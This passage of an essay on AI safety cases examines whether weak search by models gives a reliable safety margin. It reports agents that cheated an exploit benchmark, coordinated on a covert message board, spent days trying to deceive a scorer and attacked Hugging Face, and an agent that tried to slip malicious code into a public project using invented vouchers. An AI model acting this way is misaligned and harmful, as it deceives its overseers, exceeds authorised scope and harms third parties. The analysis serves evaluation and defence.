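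The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Most of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

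Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw couldn't produce the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered they could leave notes for one another on a service they all used to install software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack.

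Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would study their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to deceive this scorer, though OpenAI had set up no such check and they could simply have submitted the flags.

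OpenAI and METR give slightly different accounts of why the agents turned to Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions. METR concludes that they mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. METR's account is more detailed because its investigators had the agents' raw reasoning, but they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it and found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score, and the harm to Hugging Face was a by-product.

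The incident shows how a low overall rate can hide a strong disposition. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them used the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Most of the other agents never reached the board. They might have held back more often if they had, since the agents on the board had mostly been looking for a way to cheat before they arrived. Agents on the board also had encouragement, since they assigned work to one another and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in other settings. A LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and took no part.

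Later tests support the view that disposition mattered. OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software that customers get. That setup presumably doesn't make the model a hundred times worse at searching. The finding is preliminary and comes from the developer, but it suggests that an evaluator who tested only the safer setup could easily mistake the model's restraint for inability.

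### One search or twelve hundred

No single agent carried out the whole attack. One agent found exposed login details and posted them. The next day, it found the first way to extract data. A second agent repeated that discovery and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to build on it. A third gained much deeper access that afternoon and became one of the attack's coordinators.

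METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, some agents volunteered for experiments that would inform the others but were likely to ruin their own tasks. A lone agent couldn't benefit from such an experiment, because it would have no run left in which to use the result. METR cautions that it would need more experiments to know how hard each milestone was, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. Agents duplicated work and got into conflicts, and they never found a general way past the scorer during the period METR studied.

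Sharing progress raises a group's chance of finding a harmful route far more than repeated independent attempts do. Suppose a route has three stages, and any one agent has a 1% chance of getting through each. An isolated agent completes the route about once in a million attempts, so 1,200 isolated agents making one attempt each have a 0.12% chance of even one success. If agents post what works, as these did on the message board, others can start from the last completed stage, much as Simon's watchmaker could resume from a stable subassembly. The group then needs about 100 attempts per stage, or 300 in all, so 1,200 agents are almost certain to be enough.

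Testing agents one at a time would miss harmful routes that they find only when they share a record. An evaluator should run one set of agents in strict isolation and another with a shared record, giving both sets the same total budget. If only the second set finds the harmful route, the safety margin depends on keeping the agents isolated. That may be hard, because isolation failed for the agents at OpenAI.

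### Unrequested actions in AISI's tests

AISI had a smaller incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

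Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none. The 19 actions are weaker evidence than 19 separate incidents would be, because most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public offers of help along with accounts that later agents found and reused.

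AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going out of bounds.

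AISI has since studied such behaviour in simulations. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install.

In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test, which gives models difficult or impossible tasks without production safeguards and is based on lessons from the Hugging Face incident. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement left out less favourable independent findings, which OpenAI did include in its system card.

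The two results can both be right, because the tests present different temptations. Completing an attack also requires both ability and willingness. Suppose an older model can complete an attack in 10% of runs when asked, and goes ahead unasked 60% of the time when it is able to. A newer model can complete the attack in 90% of runs but goes ahead unasked only 30% of the time. The newer model will then carry out unrequested attacks in 27% of runs and the older one in 6%, even though the newer one is less willing. Without runs of the same simulation in which the model is asked to attack, nobody can tell whether the increase AISI found came from ability, willingness or both.

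### Were these routes rare?

A defender of the safety margin could reply that none of this involved a rare combination. The agents may have had many harmful routes within easy reach, and faulty tests may have pushed them towards those routes. A good deal of evidence supports this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, each unsolved task turned up there about 47 times as often as each of the others. Agents also joined the board more often when they had larger reasoning budgets. And two agents independently broke out of the same layer of their test environment on the same day, which would be very unlikely if the way out had been a one-in-a-billion combination.

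The agents also had some practice. OpenAI reviewed earlier training and found that models had occasionally earned rewards by probing their surroundings for unintended tools, and that this probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. By July, such tactics were more habitual than new. OpenAI's phrase "rare and unexpected confluence of events" describes the circumstances of the incident. Under those circumstances, the first steps weren't especially hard to find.

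Smaller violations are common. In AISI's cyber evaluations, every model tried cheating at least sometimes, by taking prohibited or out-of-scope actions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

Faulty tests don't explain everything. In some of the runs in AISI's incident, the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. The attack on Hugging Face combined several previously unknown flaws, so it was far from a single easy step. Real assignments can also be impossible or badly specified, which makes the blocked condition a realistic test.

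A defender who gives this reply also concedes most of what matters for ordinary use, because weak search offers little protection when harmful routes are common. The defender can still claim that these incidents don't test whether agents can find rare combinations. That seems right, because the agents had plenty of feedback and many alternatives when a step failed, as in the simulated attacks.

An evaluator can estimate the risk from undiscovered routes by counting the harmful runs whose route no other run used. Suppose 20 of 200 isolated runs end in harm, and 15 of those 20 each use a route that no other run used. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then puts the chance that the next run will cause harm by a new route at about 15 in 200, or 7.5%. Closing the known routes would therefore leave most of the risk in place. If all 20 runs use the same route, closing it may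 remove most of the risk, but the evaluator should rerun the test afterwards because the agents may use another.

Testing whether agents find a rare harmful combination requires planting one in a simulated task. The evaluator can build in a harmful shortcut that gives no sign of progress until every step is right, close any other shortcuts, and lengthen the planted one until agents stop finding it. Running the task at each length both with and without asking agents to find the shortcut will show whether they stopped because they couldn't find it or because they weren't looking for it.

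## How much weight the margin can carry in a decision to deploy

If some margin remains after all these tests, the developer still has to decide whether to release the system and justify that decision. In nuclear power, aviation and several other industries, the justification is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that a safety case covers a system's whole life, from early development to retirement.

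### Where weak search enters a safety case

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds: the system can't cause the harm (inability), it is prevented from doing so (control), it wouldn't do so even if it could (trustworthiness), or a reliable adviser vouches for its safety (deference). An inability argument has to hold with every restriction removed, even if anyone can download the model. Many claims about weak search don't meet that standard. If a model seldom finds a harmful combination because the developer withholds tools, isolates its agents or monitors failed attempts, the developer is making a control argument and has to show that those measures will last.

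The inability argument begins with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The red team lists ways a user or the system could cause the harm, and designs harmless proxy tasks that require the same abilities. The system fails these tasks even after training on human demonstrations. The developer then has to argue that this training would have revealed the ability if it existed, that the system will not gain the ability during deployment, and that the red team is roughly as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies.

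Weak search supports only a small part of the case for deployment. Any red team will miss some strategies, and the system may find one of them. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could argue this is unlikely by testing how well the system plans. That was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but the argument is much harder to make now that one language model has matched the best conventional planners and two others have taken over a network with no planted attack route.

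*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks this into smaller claims until test results can support each one. One is that the system can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. To support it, the evaluator chooses hacking exercises as proxy tasks, measures how non-experts and apprentices score on them, and shows that the system doesn't close the gap between them.

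The template has the evaluator test the least demanding attacks, on the assumption that a system that fails at those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. The evidence on search makes this assumption risky, since models found AISI's seven-step attack harder than its 32-step one. Goemans and colleagues also accept that nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance. To deal with these, the developer has to monitor how people use the system, revise the safety case when a new attack appears, and be ready to take the system offline. A dangerous combination that nobody has thought of may be one of these new attacks, in which case a low score on the proxy tasks is little evidence that the system won't find it.

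Goemans and colleagues list several ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the system does badly. A government may have private training data that brings out abilities the evaluators never saw. Harm may spread before anyone can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments and later ones would not, because models would eventually cross the danger thresholds. For biological weapons, at least one developer had to give up its inability argument less than 18 months later.

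### Anthropic's buffer and what replaced it

Anthropic (2023) made an early attempt to quantify the margin. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without better techniques. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of concern, and it promised to test after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided a warning would therefore have at most four times the effective compute at its next test, still a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern. Because tools and fine-tuning improve between training runs, Anthropic also promised to test every three months.

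Effective compute is a poor unit for a search margin. Better memory settings can improve a model's results, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, without using up any of a buffer measured in effective compute. A test every three months can detect such a gain only after it has happened. Anthropic conceded in the same document that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do.

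The next major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), replaced the fixed buffer with a judgement. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it could not measure how much they added. The assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold unless widely available techniques advanced surprisingly fast. Anthropic allowed some headroom in case someone modified or stole the model in the following months, but it gave no figure and called such effects very difficult to estimate.

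Under this version, Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Applied to weak search, this rule would be more useful than a numerical buffer, because an unmeasured margin would count as zero.

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that its models posed a low biological risk. The models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, although passing didn't prove that the risk was high (Anthropic, 2026). The company had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish. In unclear cases like this one, Anthropic had introduced the stricter safeguards without waiting for certainty.

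The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still gives a limited role to arguments based on what AI systems can't do. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that AI systems with access to sensitive assets won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. While the risk is "merely plausible", this argument may rely heavily on limits to what the systems can do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to combine tests of ability with restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the systems aren't inclined to deceive.

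Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2026 revision of the policy removed all references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously listed as a capability under assessment. So the policy has no threshold for cyber operations, the field with the best evidence about combinatorial search. Eleven other companies have adopted broadly similar frameworks, and they may treat a model's inability differently.

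### Two invented harms

An example with invented numbers can show how the corrections combine. Two harms each require eight steps with twenty options per step, which gives 25.6 billion combinations for each. Each harm appears to have only one working route.

For the rehearsable harm, attackers have a private copy of the target, can see when a step has worked, can fail as often as they like, and can have a program check the result. For the one-shot harm, they see no sign of progress until every step is complete, a failure ends their chances, and nobody can tell beforehand whether a plan will work.

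A hundred people want to cause each harm before the next retest. The margin in the table is the average number of tries needed for one success, divided by the number of tries available to all the attackers together:

| After this step | Rehearsable harm: tries needed | Margin | One-shot harm: tries needed | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting combinations, one try available | 25.6 billion | 25.6 billion | 25.6 billion | 25.6 billion |
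| Unaided test, one try available | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Repeated attempts | 100 million | 10 | 100 million | 1 million |
| Tools | 40 | None | 390,000 | 3,900 |
| Further training | 27 | None | 15,000 | 150 |
| Simulated attacks | 27 or fewer | None | 1,500 | 15 |
| Harm nobody requested | 27 or fewer | None | 1,500 | 14 |

In the unaided test, the model picks the right option at each step one time in ten, so it completes all eight steps once in 100 million tries. Each of the hundred attackers can try the rehearsable harm 100,000 times, for ten million tries in all, but can try the one-shot harm only once. They could ask the model for thousands of one-shot plans, but this wouldn't help because they couldn't tell which plan was right.

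Tools raise the model's success rate at each step to one in five. For the rehearsable harm, they also record which steps have worked, so the model needs about five tries per step, or 40 for all eight steps. For the one-shot harm, the tools have nothing to record, so the model still has to get all eight steps right in a single attempt. Further training raises the rate to three in ten. Simulated attacks then show that each harm has ten working routes instead of one.

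Finally, ten ordinary agents with no harmful instructions start down the same kind of route. They raise the number of tries at the one-shot harm from 100 to 110, which barely changes the margin against it. Nearly all ten would succeed at the rehearsable harm if they kept going.

In the unaided test, the two harms appear to have equal safety margins. Retries and tools eliminate the margin for the rehearsable harm, even without further training. After all the corrections, including the one for further training, the one-shot harm has a margin of 14, which means about a 7% chance that someone succeeds before the retest. Without further training, that chance is about 0.3%. On these figures, a developer willing to accept a 1% risk of the one-shot harm could release the current model but not its successor.

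The remaining margin is also fragile. If someone finds a way to rehearse the first four steps separately, the successor has to guess only the last four. Even if only one route works, that takes about 120 tries on average, so the 110 tries available give about a 60% chance of success. A simulator that reliably showed which plans work would reduce the margin even more, because each attacker could check thousands of plans before choosing one.

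Small measurement errors matter too, because they compound across steps. If the model's true success rate at each step is 13% and the evaluator measures 10%, the true chance of completing all eight steps is about eight times the estimate. The evaluator can't easily check the estimate by running the whole task, because showing that the success rate is below one in 390,000 would take more than a million straight failures.

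### Events that void a measurement

Any of these events should trigger a new test:

- The developer releases a new checkpoint, even under the same name. AISI warns that notable jumps in ability don't always require a new model release.
- Someone connects the model to a new tool. The tools that matter most provide memory, partial feedback or a verifier.
- The price per attempt falls. If it falls to a tenth, attackers with a fixed budget can make ten times as many tries, which would use up the rehearsable harm's margin of 10 even without tools. The one-shot harm keeps its margin because attackers run out of opportunities before they run out of money.
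- More agents begin to share results. A measurement on isolated agents doesn't apply to a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face.
- The developer publishes the model's weights, or someone steals them.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. Only changes to the model trigger these extra analyses, so a price cut or a new way for agents to share results could go unexamined until the next regular report, unless Anthropic chose to act sooner.

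Releasing the weights has the most lasting effect because the developer can't recall the copies. Clymer and colleagues explain that a developer that watches for better harnesses can respond to them only if it has kept the weights secure and can still withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model in harnesses developed later or train it with new methods. Retests can still warn defenders, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model at the expiry date.

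A safety case for releasing weights therefore has to cover every improvement people may make for as long as they use the copies. In the invented example, the current model with tools has a margin of 3,900 against the one-shot harm if only one route works. Even with the same number of attackers, that margin would disappear once later tools and training raised the model's success rate at each step from 20% to about 56%.

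### Whether to rely on the margin

People who want to count the margin in a safety case can point to well-designed encryption and to harms like the one-shot example, where it would be odd to ignore the protection. A temporary margin can also allow time to repair weaknesses or build safeguards.

The margin can also add to other protections. If there is a 7% chance that someone finds a working plan, and monitoring stops nine in ten such plans, the chance of harm falls to 0.7%. This assumes the two protections fail independently, which they may not. A plan unusual enough to be hard for the model to find may also be hard for a monitor to recognise.

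Clymer and colleagues rated arguments from tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong and fairly practical, but expected them to fail for more useful systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. This is a good reason to use these arguments while they hold and to prepare for when they no longer do.

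Critics object that the margin is hard to measure, as the compounding errors in the example show. They also argue that it can disappear without warning, as it did between two successive models on AISI's Zero Energy range, so a developer that waits for occasional successes before building safeguards may wait too long.

The third objection is that a developer has an incentive to claim that its model is unable to cause a harm, because the claim lets it put off paying for other protection. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic changed its policy partly because crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. They add that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting. A claim about weak search is especially open to this problem because the developer usually chooses the test,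 the harness and the number of attempts.

Despite the objection about incentives, a developer could reasonably use the margin to decide how soon a safeguard must be ready, while still committing to build it. The developer would then have less to gain from exaggerating the margin, though it could still use an inflated estimate to justify a delay.

Another reason not to rely on the margin is that testers may miss dangerous combinations if they search with the same models whose search is supposed to be weak. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system contains a dangerous combination, and the testers would find it 20% of the time if it existed. If they find nothing, the chance that it exists falls only to 44%. If they would find it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 9%. A report that the testers found nothing is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate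 of how often they find combinations that exist. The evaluator can estimate this roughly by planting some and counting how many the testers find, provided that the planted combinations are about as hard to find as real ones.

Attackers who use the same models will probably miss the same routes, which provides some protection. But they may also bring different knowledge, use a later model or make far more attempts. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions every day.

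Better search also helps people find and repair weaknesses before an attacker uses them, as AISI's engineers did with the five-step route through their own cloud platform. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding software flaws with recent models, and the NCSC has published advice on using them this way. Defenders also have some advantages over attackers, because they can inspect private source code, run tests without hiding them and, if the developer agrees, use a new model before the public can.

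Better search can also help defenders, which is a good argument against trying to keep models bad at it, but losing the safety margin could still do harm. Defenders benefit only if they use the better search and repair what it finds in time, and an attacker may need just one weakness they missed. Defenders also benefit more in some fields than in others. A software company can fix a flaw within days, but a weakness in a physical system may take years to remove, and some biological vulnerabilities can't be removed at all.
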